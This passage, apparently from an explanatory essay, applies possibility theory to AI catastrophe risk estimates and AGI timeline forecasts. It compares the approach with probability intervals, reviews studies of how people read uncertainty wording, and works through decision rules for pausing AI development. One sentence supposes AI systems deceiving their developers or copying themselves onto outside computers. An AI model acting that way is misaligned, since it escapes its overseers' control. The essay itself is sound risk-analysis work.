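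Carlsmith also describes the 5% as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, since a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. For example, systems that lack some of the listed abilities might still seek power. The possibility of 0.16 is therefore an upper limit only for the path that the premises describe. Presenting it as the possibility of AI catastrophe would imply that the dangers it leaves out are small.

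### Degrees for the probability itself

The most promising way around these problems is to attach the degrees of possibility to the probability of catastrophe instead of to the catastrophe. Dubois and Prade trace the idea to Zadeh, who used it for statements in which the probability is itself vague, such as "quite probable". Let r be the probability of catastrophe by 2100. The forecaster who believes in a range of 5% to 30%, but isn't sure of its limits, might choose these degrees:

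| Value of r | Degree |
|---|---|
| 5% to 30% | 1 |
| 1% to 5%, or 30% to 60% | 0.4 |
| Below 1%, or above 60% | 0.1 |

The statement "r is between 5% and 30%" now has a possibility of 1 and a necessity of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and "r is between 1% and 60%" has a necessity of 0.9. The statement "r is at least 5%" also has a necessity of 0.6. The restriction on Π and N still holds, but it applies to statements about r, where it does little harm. The statement "r is above 60%" has a possibility of 0.1 and a necessity of 0, which is reasonable for an extreme value.

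Risks also accumulate correctly over time, because the forecaster combines the yearly risks using ordinary probability. Suppose the yearly risk is the same every year, and every value from 0.5% to 2% has degree 1. The forecaster calculates the 50-year risk for each yearly value and gives it the same degree. All 50-year risks from 22% to 64% then have degree 1.

The main drawback is that r becomes hard to interpret. For a bent coin, r is the share of heads in a long series of tosses, but for a one-off catastrophe it isn't clear what the forecaster is uncertain about. *A possibilistic hierarchical model for behaviour under uncertainty* (2002) says that earlier models of this kind "do not have a clear operational meaning". It supplies one by introducing another person who has a definite probability and trades at the corresponding price. The degrees then describe bets on whether that person will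 accept a given price. De Cooman builds a more general model on the same idea, in which a modeller assigns a lower probability to the event that somebody else will find a bet desirable.

In a footnote, Carlsmith suggests a more practical interpretation, in which r is the probability the forecaster would reach after thinking about the question for six months. A forecaster could do this and publish the result, which would test the degrees of possibility and necessity. It would not show whether the considered answer was better than the quick one.

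The degrees 0.4 and 0.1 also need a justification, just as the original 10% did. And anyone who has to make a decision must still reduce the table to something simpler. If the degrees are upper probabilities, they correspond to a weight of 0.6 on the range 5% to 30%, 0.3 on the range 1% to 60%, and 0.1 on the whole range from 0 to 100%. The overall probability of catastrophe is highest if r is at the top of each range, and lowest if it is at the bottom:

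Highest: 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.46

Lowest: 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.033

The table therefore gives a probability interval of about 3% to 46%. It is useful to know how much the forecaster's doubts have widened the original range, but the result a decision-maker can use is still an interval, not a possibility and a necessity.

A probability distribution over r is the better-known alternative. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay based on a survey of 42 people, uses one with a modified version of Carlsmith's premises. The average answers multiply to 18.7%, close to the 23.2% respondents gave when asked for the risk directly. Modeling the uncertainty in each step gives a best estimate of 1.6% and a better-than-even chance that the true risk is below 3%. The essay explains that a very low probability at any one step is enough to make the whole product low, so low-risk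 worlds outnumber high-risk ones.

A decision about a single catastrophe depends on the average of the probability distribution over the risk r, not on where most of the distribution lies. Suppose there is a 90% chance that r is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 60%. The risk is then very probably below 3%, but the overall probability of catastrophe is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 60% = 6.9%. Any probability distribution over r reduces to a single number in this way, so a decision based on it again loses the information about the evidence.

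Possibility represents complete ignorance about r better than probability does. A forecaster who knows nothing about r can give every value degree 1, and that assignment stays the same on any scale. No probability distribution does this. Spreading probability evenly over all values from 0.1% to 100% makes a risk above 10% about 90% probable, while spreading it evenly over the powers of ten in the same range makes it only 33% probable, although both look like neutral choices.

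### The same cases as plain intervals

An interval such as "5% to 30%" needs no conversion. It is the simplest kind of imprecise probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, researchers use this family of models in fields including statistics, psychology and economics. The table compares the interval with the nearest normalised pair of possibility and necessity values for several cases. For accumulated risks, the pair comes from applying the maximum rule to the upper limits for each part.

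| Case | Possibility and necessity | Probability interval |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence supports 5% to 30% | Π = 0.30, N = 0 | 5% to 30% |
| A fair coin lands heads | Π = 1, N = 0 | Exactly 50% |
| One of two unknown teams wins | Π = 1, N = 0 | 0 to 100% |
| Ten independent routes, each 2% to 10% | Π = 0.10, N = 0 | 18% to 65% |
| 0.5% to 1% a year for 50 years | Π = 0.01, N = 0 | 22% to 39% |
| Six premises, each up to ten points higher or lower than in Carlsmith's estimate | Π = 0.25 by product or 0.50 by minimum, N = 0 | 1.6% to 13% |

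The interval does better in every row except the one for the unknown teams, where the two are equivalent. It distinguishes the fair coin from the unknown match and keeps the lower limit. In the two rows with accumulated risks, the possibility is below even the bottom of the interval.

Intervals also have weaknesses. In the last row, a modest doubt about each premise makes the highest answer eight times the lowest. If the ten routes might be related in some unknown way, their interval widens to 2–100%. An interval also treats all values inside it alike and excludes all others, so a forecaster who says "5% to 30%" seems to be sure that the answer isn't 31%. Degrees for r avoid this sharp cutoff, but they require a table that few readers could interpret.

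Troffaes and colleagues see the main attraction of possibility measures in how easy they are to calculate with. Finding the upper limit for any event takes a single maximum, while more general sets of probabilities can require linear programming. This is worth having with thousands of outcomes, but a yes-or-no question about catastrophe has only two. (A forecast spread over many possible dates gives the conversions more to work with.)

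An expert may be confident that AI systems are more likely to deceive their developers than to copy themselves onto outside computers, yet be unable to give a probability interval for either. An ordinal possibility scale can still record that ranking. With several such rankings, researchers can find the least possible step in a chain of events and test it first. But a ranking alone can't show whether a safeguard is worth its cost.

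## Putting a timeline forecast into possibility and necessity

A yes-or-no question about catastrophe has two outcomes, and one of them must have possibility 1, so a forecaster chooses only the possibility of the other. A question about when a milestone will arrive has an outcome for every year, plus "never". Arrival by 2035, for example, must still have a possibility of 1 or a necessity of 0. But as the date gets later, the possibility of arrival rises to 1, and then its necessity starts to rise from 0. A forecaster can therefore use one distribution to express both doubt about early dates and confidence about late ones.

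People also naturally express uncertainty about dates in ranges. An expert can give a narrow range with modest confidence and wider ranges around it with more confidence. Because these ranges are nested, the evidence is consonant, and possibility theory can represent it without distortion.

### Three ranges from one expert

Suppose an expert makes three statements, at the end of 2026, about when AI will reach some well-defined milestone:

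- "I'm at least 50% sure it will be between 2030 and 2035."
- "I'm at least 80% sure it will be between 2028 and 2045."
- "I'm at least 95% sure it will be between 2027 and 2100."

Each statement gives a minimum probability for a range of dates, and that minimum is the range's necessity. If a range has necessity 0.8, every date outside it has a possibility of at most 0.2. Each date's possibility is the lowest of the upper limits that the statements set for it.

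| Date of arrival | Degree |
|---|---|
| 2030–2035 | 1 |
| 2028–2029 or 2036–2045 | 0.5 |
| 2027 or 2046–2100 | 0.2 |
| Before 2027, after 2100 or never | 0.05 |

"By the end of 2035" has a possibility of 1 because it includes years with degree 1. Its necessity is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 because the most possible way for it to be false is arrival between 2036 and 2045, which has degree 0.5. "Before 2028" has a possibility of 0.2, the degree of 2027, and a necessity of 0 because later years have degree 1.

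| Arrival by the end of | Π | N |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2029 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2034 | 1 | 0 |
| 2035 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2045 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2100 | 1 | 0.95 |

The maximum rule works here, although it badly understated the danger from ten separate routes to catastrophe. Each year from 2046 to 2100 has a possibility of 0.2, and so does the whole period, which is correct because the expert limited the total probability of everything outside 2028–2045 to 20%.

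The degrees in the distribution also give a planner information that the two columns of limits in the second table leave out. Read row by row, the table allows a 20% chance of arrival in 2027 and a 20% chance of arrival after 2045. If both were true, only 60% would be left for 2028–2045, but the expert was at least 80% sure of that range.

Dubois and Prade expect one person's ranges to be nested if the person is consistent. They would multiply the possibility degrees, instead of taking the lowest, if the statements came from three independent experts. The degree for "after 2100 or never" would then fall from 0.05 to 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.005, so an analyst who mistook one person's three statements for independent evidence would set it ten times too low.

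Turning the degrees back into probabilities requires information the expert didn't give. *Probabilistic approximations of possibility measures and fiducial inference for discrete models* (Martin and Patel, 2026) gives each level of possibility a probability equal to its distance from the next level down. The dates with degree 0.2 therefore share a probability of 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15, and the method allows any division among them. The probability for 2027 is about 0.3% if every year gets an equal share, but 7.5% if the early and late sides get half each.

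### Converting a published forecast

Forecasters more often publish a probability for each period. The most specific conversion gives each period the sum of all the probabilities no larger than its own:

| Period | Probability | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| By 2028 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 2029–2032 | 0.30 | 1 |
| 2033–2040 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 2041–2060 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Later or never | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The original forecast gives "by 2032" a probability of 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.45. After the conversion, its possibility is 1 and its necessity is 1 − 0.70 = 0.30. The 45% has become "between 30% and 100%", although the forecaster expressed no such doubt. The inverse pignistic conversion, which suits opinions better, widens the range further. Its possibility degrees are 0.70, 1, 0.95, 0.85 and 0.50, so "by 2032" has a necessity of only 0.05.

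As with the catastrophe forecast, the result also depends on how the forecaster divides up the future. Suppose the forecaster splits 2041–2060 into two decades with a probability of 0.10 each, without changing their opinion. Under the most specific conversion, the possibility of "by 2028" was 0.25, the sum of its own probability of 0.15 and the 0.10 for "later or never". Both new decades are also less probable than "by 2028", so their probabilities are added and its possibility rises to 0.45. The possibility of "later or never" rises from 0.10 to 0.30 because it ties with the two decades.

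The inverse pignistic conversion reacts less, moving "by 2028" from 0.70 to 0.75, but only because its limits were already so loose.

### What densities and fixed bins repair

The jump happens because the conversion ranks periods by their total probability, which depends on their length. *Probabilistic classification from possibilistic data* (2026) requires a conversion to preserve the order of the probabilities, so that a more probable outcome is also more possible. But for dates, that order depends on how the timeline is divided into bins. The period 2041–2060 ranks above "by 2028" as a single twenty-year bin, but if it is split into two ten-year bins, neither ranks above "by 2028".

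Ranking the periods by probability per year, or density, removes this effect. If the forecast starts from the beginning of 2027, the first two periods both have a density of 7.5% a year, 2033–2040 has about 3.1%, and 2041–2060 has 1%. Splitting 2041–2060 leaves both halves at 1% a year, so the degrees don't change. Dubois and Prade use this ranking for continuous quantities.

Density also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. *Three Lectures on Probability and Statistics* (2016) notes that a region of highest density generally does not remain one after a nonlinear change of scale. A forecaster who thinks in multiples, so that going from 2 to 4 years away counts as much as going from 10 to 20, is using a logarithmic scale. For the same forecast, "by 2028" has a possibility of 1 when density is measured per year, because it ties for the highest density, but only about 0.26 on a logarithmic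 scale.

A more limited fix is for every forecaster to use the same periods in every survey, so that a change in a degree reflects a change in opinion. The degrees still depend on the periods, so a possibility of 0.25 isn't comparable with 0.25 from a survey that uses different periods. One-year periods give nearly the same result as ranking by density.

A third method widens a range outwards from the median, keeping equal probability in the two tails. The possibility of any date is then twice the probability of the smaller tail that starts at that date. "By 2028" gets 2 × 0.15 = 0.30, however the dates are binned and on either scale. *On Reparameterization Invariant Bayesian Point Estimates and Credible Regions* (2021) argues that such central ranges are unsuitable when the most probable value lies at the edge or the middle is improbable, and that they don't extend to several dimensions.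 Dates have only one dimension, but the first objection would apply to a forecaster who expects the milestone either very soon or not for a century.

The next table shows whichever of the two numbers is informative. Where only Π appears, N is 0, and where only N appears, Π is 1. (The density row ranks "later or never" last.)

| Ranking | By 2028 (15%) | By 2032 (45%) | By 2040 (70%) | By 2060 (90%) |
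|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published bins | Π = 0.25 | N = 0.30 | N = 0.55 | N = 0.90 |
| 2041–2060 split in two | Π = 0.45 | N = 0.30 | N = 0.70 | N = 0.70 |
| Probability per year | Π = 1, N = 0 | N = 0.45 | N = 0.70 | N = 0.90 |
| Outwards from the median | Π = 0.30 | Π = 0.90 | N = 0.40 | N = 0.80 |

All of these limits are correct. *Valid and efficient imprecise-probabilistic inference with partial priors, II. General framework* (2022) allows the conversion to use any ranking, and an event's possibility is never lower than its probability. The ranking affects only which questions get tight limits. An analyst who cares only about early arrival could rank dates from earliest to latest, which makes the possibility of "by 2028" 0.15 and that of "by 2032" 0.45. But these values only repeat the original probabilities, and the necessity of arrival by any given date is then 0.

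Ranking by density can also mislead readers about the forecaster's main expectation, because the most probable date, not the median, gets degree 1. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that their medians were somewhat later. Converting their forecast by density would give 2027 a possibility of 1, although they thought a later date was more likely than not.

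### "Never" is an outcome too

A distribution over dates is complete only if it covers the case where the milestone never arrives. "Never" has no length in years, so it has no ordinary density, and the analyst has to decide where to rank it. In the example, "never" keeps a possibility of 0.10 if the analyst ranks it last. If the analyst instead ranks it first because its probability is concentrated on a single outcome, its possibility becomes 1, and the necessity of "by 2060" drops from 0.90 to 0.

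In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 timelines survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, which leaves 20% for "later or never". If AGI comes by 2100, the experts' median forecast gives a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

Multiplying these by 80% gives a rough overall forecast, with a 20% probability of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% by 2100. The overall median falls in the late 2050s, several years after the headline date of 2050. This forecast combines separate panel medians, so it may not match any one expert's view.

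This forecast has five outcomes (up to 2039, 2040–2050, 2051–2065, 2066–2100, and later or never), each with a probability of 20%. Because the probabilities are equal, both standard conversions give every outcome a possibility of 1. The conversions therefore make the panel's detailed forecast vacuous, simply because the institute reported quartiles.

Working outwards from the median avoids this. It gives "by 2039" a possibility of 0.40 and "by 2065" a necessity of 0.20. An analyst who converts only the conditional years leaves out "later or never". That would raise the necessity of "by 2065" to 0.50 and make arrival by 2100 certain, even though the experts were unsure whether AGI would come this century.

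Some forecasts assume there will be no slowdown. Assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, which is roughly an AI that a company would choose over the best human research team working without AI. To remove the assumption, an analyst has to give a slowdown its own degree of possibility. If nothing known rules out a slowdown that delays the milestone beyond 2027, arrival after 2027 has a possibility of 1, so arrival by the end of 2027 has a necessity of 0, however strong the evidence about the technology.

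### A vague word and a definite date

Even a complete record of the future might not settle when "human-level AI" arrived. Suppose AI can do 70% of professional tasks in 2031, 85% in 2034 and 97% in 2038. A reader of that record might call AI "human-level" to degree 0.3, 0.7 and 1 in those years. As in the deep snow example, these degrees form a fuzzy set that describes what the term means, so the 0.7 isn't a possibility that the milestone arrived in 2034.

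A forecaster needs a definite event before assigning degrees of possibility to its date. The institute's definition nearly provides one. It requires a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labor. People could still argue about which tasks are economically useful, so under the survey's rules a majority of the panel decides whether the definition has been met. That decision has a definite date, but it could come well after the first system that meets the definition. A footnote to the published results describes the milestone more loosely, as outperforming top humans on the "vast majority" of non-physical work tasks.

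Definitions can move a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compares two answers from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median year was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Much of the 69-year gap probably comes from how the survey framed the two questions, since machines that can do every task better should be able to automate all labor fairly soon afterwards. The median on the forecasting site Metaculus was about 2033 in early 2026, but its definition of AGI is less demanding than many others.

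Sarma and colleagues also distinguish the first existence of a capability from its widespread use and from its effects on society. Someone who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Each milestone needs its own distribution, because averaging them would produce dates for an event that nobody has defined.

Sometimes the vagueness does create real uncertainty, as when a planner reads "human-level AI by 2040" and can't tell which of two definitions the forecaster had in mind. The planner should then give each date the higher of its two degrees of possibility, which keeps every date that either definition allows. The resulting distribution is wider because the planner doesn't know what the forecaster meant, and asking the forecaster could remove that uncertainty.

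A clearly defined milestone can still be hard to predict. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) define an "automated coder" as an AI that the leading company would keep instead of its human software engineers if it could use only one or the other for coding. They had forecast its arrival from the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, but they acknowledge that it's unclear what length would be enough, or whether any finite length would be. Degrees of possibility can describe this uncertainty about the world.

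### What the pair adds to a median and a range

Forecasters often summarise a timeline as a median with an 80% range. Suppose the expert with the three ranges had instead given a median of 2034 and an 80% range of 2028 to 2045, with 10% on each side:

| Arrival | Median and 80% range | Possibility and necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2028 | 10% | 0 to 20% |
| By the end of 2034 | 50% | 0 to 100% |
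| By the end of 2045 | 90% | 80 to 100% |

The ordinary summary is more informative in every row, and at the median the pair gives the planner no information. Dubois and Prade acknowledge this kind of loss. A range with a single confidence level is less informative than two quantiles because it doesn't record how much probability lies on each side of the range. When an expert can also give a median, Dubois and Prade recommend a belief function with non-overlapping ranges.

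The pair is the better summary if the expert can't divide the remaining 20% between early and late arrival, because a median and two quantiles would then imply knowledge that the expert doesn't have. But the original sentence, "at least 80% sure it will be between 2028 and 2045", avoids this problem just as well and needs no theory. The advantage of the distribution is that readers can use it to work out what the three sentences together imply for any other question, such as whether the milestone could arrive in 2027 or after 2060.

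Low degrees of possibility are the most useful for planning because, as Martin and Patel stress, high ones carry little information. Suppose a safeguard takes three years to build and the planner wants it ready before the possibility of arrival exceeds 0.1. The expert's distribution already gives 2027 a possibility of 0.2, so work should have started by now. A decision that relies on AI having arrived, such as closing a training programme, would have to wait until 2045, when necessity reaches 0.8. The ends of the 80% range suggest nearly the same two dates. The new information comes from the third statement, which limits "after 2100 or never" to 5%, and the expert could have added that to an ordinary summary too.

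Recent forecasts have also failed on outcomes to which they gave low degrees. In August 2026, even the most aggressive model-based forecast by Lifland and colleagues gave less than a 4% chance of AI speeding up AI progress at least 1.7-fold by November. After the evaluator METR reported on progress at Anthropic that month, they estimated that the speedup had reached 1.7-fold. They now see a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The institute's panel answered in April and May, months before this evidence appeared.

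A planner can allow for such errors by discounting the expert. With a reliability of 80%, the planner multiplies each possibility by 0.8 and adds 0.2, so the possibility of "before 2028" rises from 0.2 to 0.36 and the necessity of "by the end of 2035" falls from 0.5 to 0.4. But discounting widens the forecast toward both earlier and later dates, while the recent errors were in one direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that over 18 months superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most, and that AI experts did better but still underestimated it. If that pattern continues, the planner should also move the expert's ranges earlier, an adjustment that no conversion formula makes.

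## What decision-makers understand and how they could choose

If an adviser tells a minister that an AI catastrophe this century has a possibility of 1 and a necessity of 0, the statement gives no information about whether one will happen. But a minister who knows only the everyday meanings of the two words could take it as a warning or as reassurance. Even a minister who understands the two numbers needs a rule for acting on them, because an ordinary cost-benefit calculation requires a single probability.

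### "Unlikely" and "a small possibility"

Two phrases can express much the same probability but draw a listener's attention to opposite outcomes, which the psychologist Teigen (2025) calls directionality. "A chance" and "a possibility" draw attention to the event happening, while "a doubt" and "an uncertainty" draw it to the event not happening. In Teigen's example, one economist says it is possible that the oil price will reach $20 in October, and another says this is not quite certain. "Not quite certain" suggests a higher probability, but it makes the listener think about the price not reaching $20.

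Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues measured the effect in eight experiments with 4,150 participants, reported in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*. In the first experiment, 301 UK residents read climate forecasts that used one of four phrases. They estimated the probability, chose a reason to complete a sentence such as "It is unlikely that the area will be flooded, because …", and judged whether a scientist who used the phrase agreed with colleagues.

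| Phrase | Average probability | Chose a reason against the event | Thought the scientist disagreed with colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is unlikely | 19% | 91% | 53% |
| The likelihood is low | 18% | 86% | 35% |
| There is a small probability | 15% | 43% | 26% |
| There is a small possibility | 15% | 21% | 22% |

The wording affected people's concern less consistently. In a later experiment with 802 people, "unlikely", "a small probability" and "10–33%" produced similar levels of concern about 3 °C of warming. In another, with 873 people, the positive wording raised concern about temperature. Juanchich and colleagues also cite a computer game in which players were less likely to evacuate when told a landslide was "unlikely" than when told it had "a small probability".

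None of these experiments used the word "necessity", but they suggest how people might misread it. An adviser who explains a necessity of 0 as "not at all certain" is using a negative phrase, which makes listeners think of reasons why the event won't happen. The phrase "fully possible" makes them think of reasons why it will. The same forecast could therefore sound reassuring or threatening, depending on which half appears in a headline.

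### What "can" happen and what is "certain"

People often use "can" for the extreme end of a range. If a batch of laptop batteries lasts between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, they tend to say a battery can last 3.5 hours. Teigen and Filkuková (2013), in *Can > Will*, found that predictions of what can happen are extreme, but that people think they are probable. This is the closest available evidence that listeners might take "fully possible" to mean "likely". A forecaster who says human-level AI can arrive by 2028 may be naming the earliest date that nothing rules out, while the audience may think it is likely to arrive by then.

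In a separate paper on this preference for extremes, Juanchich et al. report that people call the minimum outcome "certain", although that exact outcome has a probability of only 5% to 10%. This makes sense if they mean that a battery will last at least 1.5 hours, which has a necessity of 1. Juanchich et al. also report that people use "unlikely" for outcomes beyond the maximum, even though those outcomes never occurred. Calling a catastrophe "unlikely" could therefore suggest that the evidence rules it out.

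A range of dates can't have a lower necessity than a narrower range inside it, because every way of missing the wide range also misses the narrow one. Yet Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues (2019) report in *Climate scientists' wide prediction intervals may be more likely* that people perceive the wider intervals as less certain. So if an expert is 50% sure that a milestone will arrive between 2030 and 2035, and 95% sure that it will arrive between 2027 and 2100, people could think the expert is less sure of the wider range.

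### Words with numbers beside them

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assigns fixed probability ranges to its likelihood terms. "Very likely" means over 90%, and "unlikely" means below 33%. The psychologist David Budescu and three colleagues tested how the public in 24 countries interprets these terms. According to Fordham Now, Fordham University's news site, the vast majority of participants took "very likely" to mean around 70%. Printing the numerical range beside the words doubled the share of correct interpretations for the most extreme terms.

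Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for the news site SciDev.Net that only 40% of people gave percentages that matched the IPCC's definitions, even with the numbers in front of them. Budescu told the reporters that participants' own views of the climate may have influenced their answers, although the researchers had stressed that they weren't asking for opinions. If so, defining "possibility" at the front of a report on AI won't be enough to make readers use that definition.

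Budescu (2016) later advised the IPCC to let its authors narrow a term's standard range when the data justify it. If "likely" meant 60% to 85% by default, an author could write "likely (65%–75%)". An AI forecaster could use the same format, with words for the general message and numbers for the limits.

The IPCC also grades its confidence in a finding, from very low to very high, based on the evidence and how much experts agree. This second scale can distinguish the fair coin from the match between unknown teams, by giving the coin's 50% very high confidence and the match's 50% very low confidence. But there are no rules for calculating with the grades, and *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* points out that researchers know little about how people respond to this deeper, less quantifiable kind of uncertainty.

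### Do ranges cost trust?

Officials may avoid giving ranges for fear of seeming incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, that tested whether this fear is justified. They involved 5,780 people in total. In the first, 1,122 participants read about UK unemployment, India's tigers or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

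| Average score | Estimate alone | With a range | With a vague sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The range made the number seem more uncertain, as it should, and the small drop in trust was not statistically significant. When van der Bles and colleagues pooled four of their experiments, a range did reduce trust, but by only 0.15 standard deviations.

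Later studies mostly support this. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 10,519 people in which ranges around COVID-19 figures slightly lowered trust in the figures but not in their source. Scimex's summary of the study, *Numbers speak louder than words when communicating uncertainty in statistics*, adds that vague statements lowered trust in both. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies, 23 of which had found no effect in either direction, and found no overall effect on trust in the source.

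The effect of admitting uncertainty depends on its type. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, covered 43 articles and found that admitting a lack of knowledge made communicators slightly more credible. Gustafson and Rice, in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, looked at 48 experiments and found that most of the harmful effects came from showing scientists in disagreement. Experts on AI risk disagree by large factors, so publishing a concerned expert's assessment beside a sceptic's shows readers the type of uncertainty most likely to reduce credibility.

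Prior opinions may also affect how people respond to uncertainty. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) hypothesized that admitting uncertainty reduces trust more when the evidence fits what people already believe. On that hypothesis, someone convinced that AI is dangerous would trust an alarming estimate less if it came with a wide range.

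The unemployment range extended only about 5% either side of the estimate, and it described the present. A range of 0 to 30% for a catastrophe by 2100 is much wider and concerns the future, so these results are only mildly reassuring. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues also halved and doubled the range, and found no significant change in how uncertain the number seemed to readers. If readers notice a range but not its width, they may respond to "0 to 30%" and "0 to 100%" in much the same way.

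### Putting the pair to a policymaker

Lawson accepts that possibility theory needs more accessible language before forecasters use it with the public. The 2024 paper suggests adverbs for the degrees, such as "somewhat" for 0.3, "substantially" for 0.7 and "absolutely" for 1. The scale has no word for values between 0.8 and 1. "Absolutely possible" also sounds like encouragement, and "substantially possible" sounds like a fairly high probability. Lawson's everyday synonyms for possibility include "plausibility", which is also the technical name of a different measure in Dempster–Shafer theory.

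Lohn sees an advantage in using familiar words like "belief" and "plausibility", since policymakers can start using them at once. But these words also have ordinary meanings, so a plausibility of 0.997 could easily sound like near-certainty. Neither Lawson's 2024 paper nor Lohn's brief reports a trial with policymakers, so the experiments on ranges and on "unlikely" are only indirect evidence. Most participants in those experiments were members of the public.

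Readers may also compare two possibilities as if they were probabilities. Ha-Duong warns that a future with a possibility of 1 is not necessarily more probable than one with a possibility of 0.6. If they are the only two futures, the first could have a probability of 40% and the second 60%.

An adviser can avoid most of these misunderstandings by leaving out the technical terms. For Π = 1 and N = 0, the adviser could write: "The evidence neither rules out a catastrophe nor shows that one will happen. It allows any probability from 0 to 100%." For Π = 0.3 and N = 0, the adviser could write: "The evidence allows a probability of up to 30% and sets no minimum." Both versions combine words with numbers, and neither gives the minister a zero on its own that could be mistaken for safety. However, this wording describes a probability interval, so anyone who prefers it has gone back to using intervals.

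The UK Met Office handles a related problem by placing each severe-weather warning on a grid of likelihood against impact. The position on the grid determines whether the warning is yellow, amber or red. A yellow warning can mean that minor disruption is likely or that severe disruption is possible but less likely, and readers have to look at the grid to tell which.

The grid separates probability from harm, and a forecaster could combine it with possibility and necessity, which separate the highest probability from the lowest. An AI catastrophe belongs in the column for the greatest impact. A forecaster with Π = 0.05 would mark only the bottom of that column. A forecaster with Π = 1 and N = 0 would shade all of it, which shows ignorance more plainly than two decimals do.

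### A pessimistic rule and an optimistic one

Possibility theory has its own rules for making decisions. They start with a value u for each result of each option, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and a degree π for each outcome. Fargier and Perny (2013), in *Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption*, set out the two main formulas, which come from Dubois and Prade:

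Pessimistic value of an option = min over outcomes of max(1 − π, u)

Optimistic value of an option = max over outcomes of min(π, u)

The pessimistic rule scores an option by its worst outcome, but discounts outcomes that are barely possible. An outcome with a possibility degree of 0.1 can't pull the score below 0.9, however terrible it is. The optimistic rule scores an option by its best outcome, and an outcome with a possibility degree of 0.1 can't raise the score above 0.1.

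Suppose a government must decide whether developers may go ahead with a much more capable AI system. Proceeding is worth 1 if all goes well and 0 if a catastrophe follows. Pausing is worth 0.6 in either case. If catastrophe has a possibility of 0.3 and no catastrophe has a possibility of 1, then:

Pessimistic value of proceeding = min(max(0, 1), max(0.7, 0)) = 0.7

Optimistic value of proceeding = max(min(1, 1), min(0.3, 0)) = 1

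Pausing has a value of 0.6 under both rules, so both favour proceeding. In general, the pessimistic value of proceeding is 1 − Π(catastrophe), and the optimistic value is 1 − N(catastrophe). A pessimistic government therefore pauses once the possibility of catastrophe exceeds 0.4, while an optimistic one pauses only once the necessity of catastrophe exceeds 0.4.

| Π and N of catastrophe | Proceeding, pessimistic value | Proceeding, optimistic value | Pessimistic choice | Optimistic choice |
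|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and 0 | 0.95 | 1 | Proceed | Proceed |
| 0.3 and 0 | 0.7 | 1 | Proceed | Proceed |
| 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Pause | Proceed |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 | Pause | Proceed |
| 1 and 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | Pause | Proceed |
| 1 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Pause | Pause |

The fourth row shows total ignorance, where the two rules give opposite advice. Dubois and Prade show in *Possibility Theory as a Basis for Qualitative Decision Theory* that the pessimistic rule then becomes the statistician Abraham Wald's rule, which judges each option by its worst possible result. With more knowledge, the pessimistic rule becomes milder because it accounts for some situations being more plausible than others.

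*Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals* (Dubois, Prade and Sabbadin, 2013) explains this family of rules with a driver choosing a route to a meeting. A driver who is confident enough that there is no traffic jam treats the route as if the delay will be short. A driver with no confidence treats it as if there will be a jam. In between, the value of the route is the driver's degree of confidence. The route's value is always the middle one of three numbers (the good value, the bad value and the confidence), whereas expected value is an average.

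An option's pessimistic value can stay the same when the stakes change. With Π = 0.3, proceeding has a pessimistic value of 0.7. If success is worth 0.8 instead of 1, the value is still 0.7. It falls only once success is worth less than 0.7.

Dubois and colleagues say their framework suits one-off decisions. Because risks don't accumulate under the maximum rule, a pessimistic government would approve 50 equally risky systems in a row as readily as one.

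### When pausing is dangerous too

The example makes the large assumption that a pause is safe. A less careful developer elsewhere might build the system first, or the world might lack an AI tool that could have stopped a pandemic. If such a disaster is also worth 0 and nothing known rules it out, the pessimistic value of pausing is 0, the same as for proceeding under total ignorance. The pessimistic rule then ranks the two options equally, while the optimistic rule still favours proceeding by 1 to 0.6.

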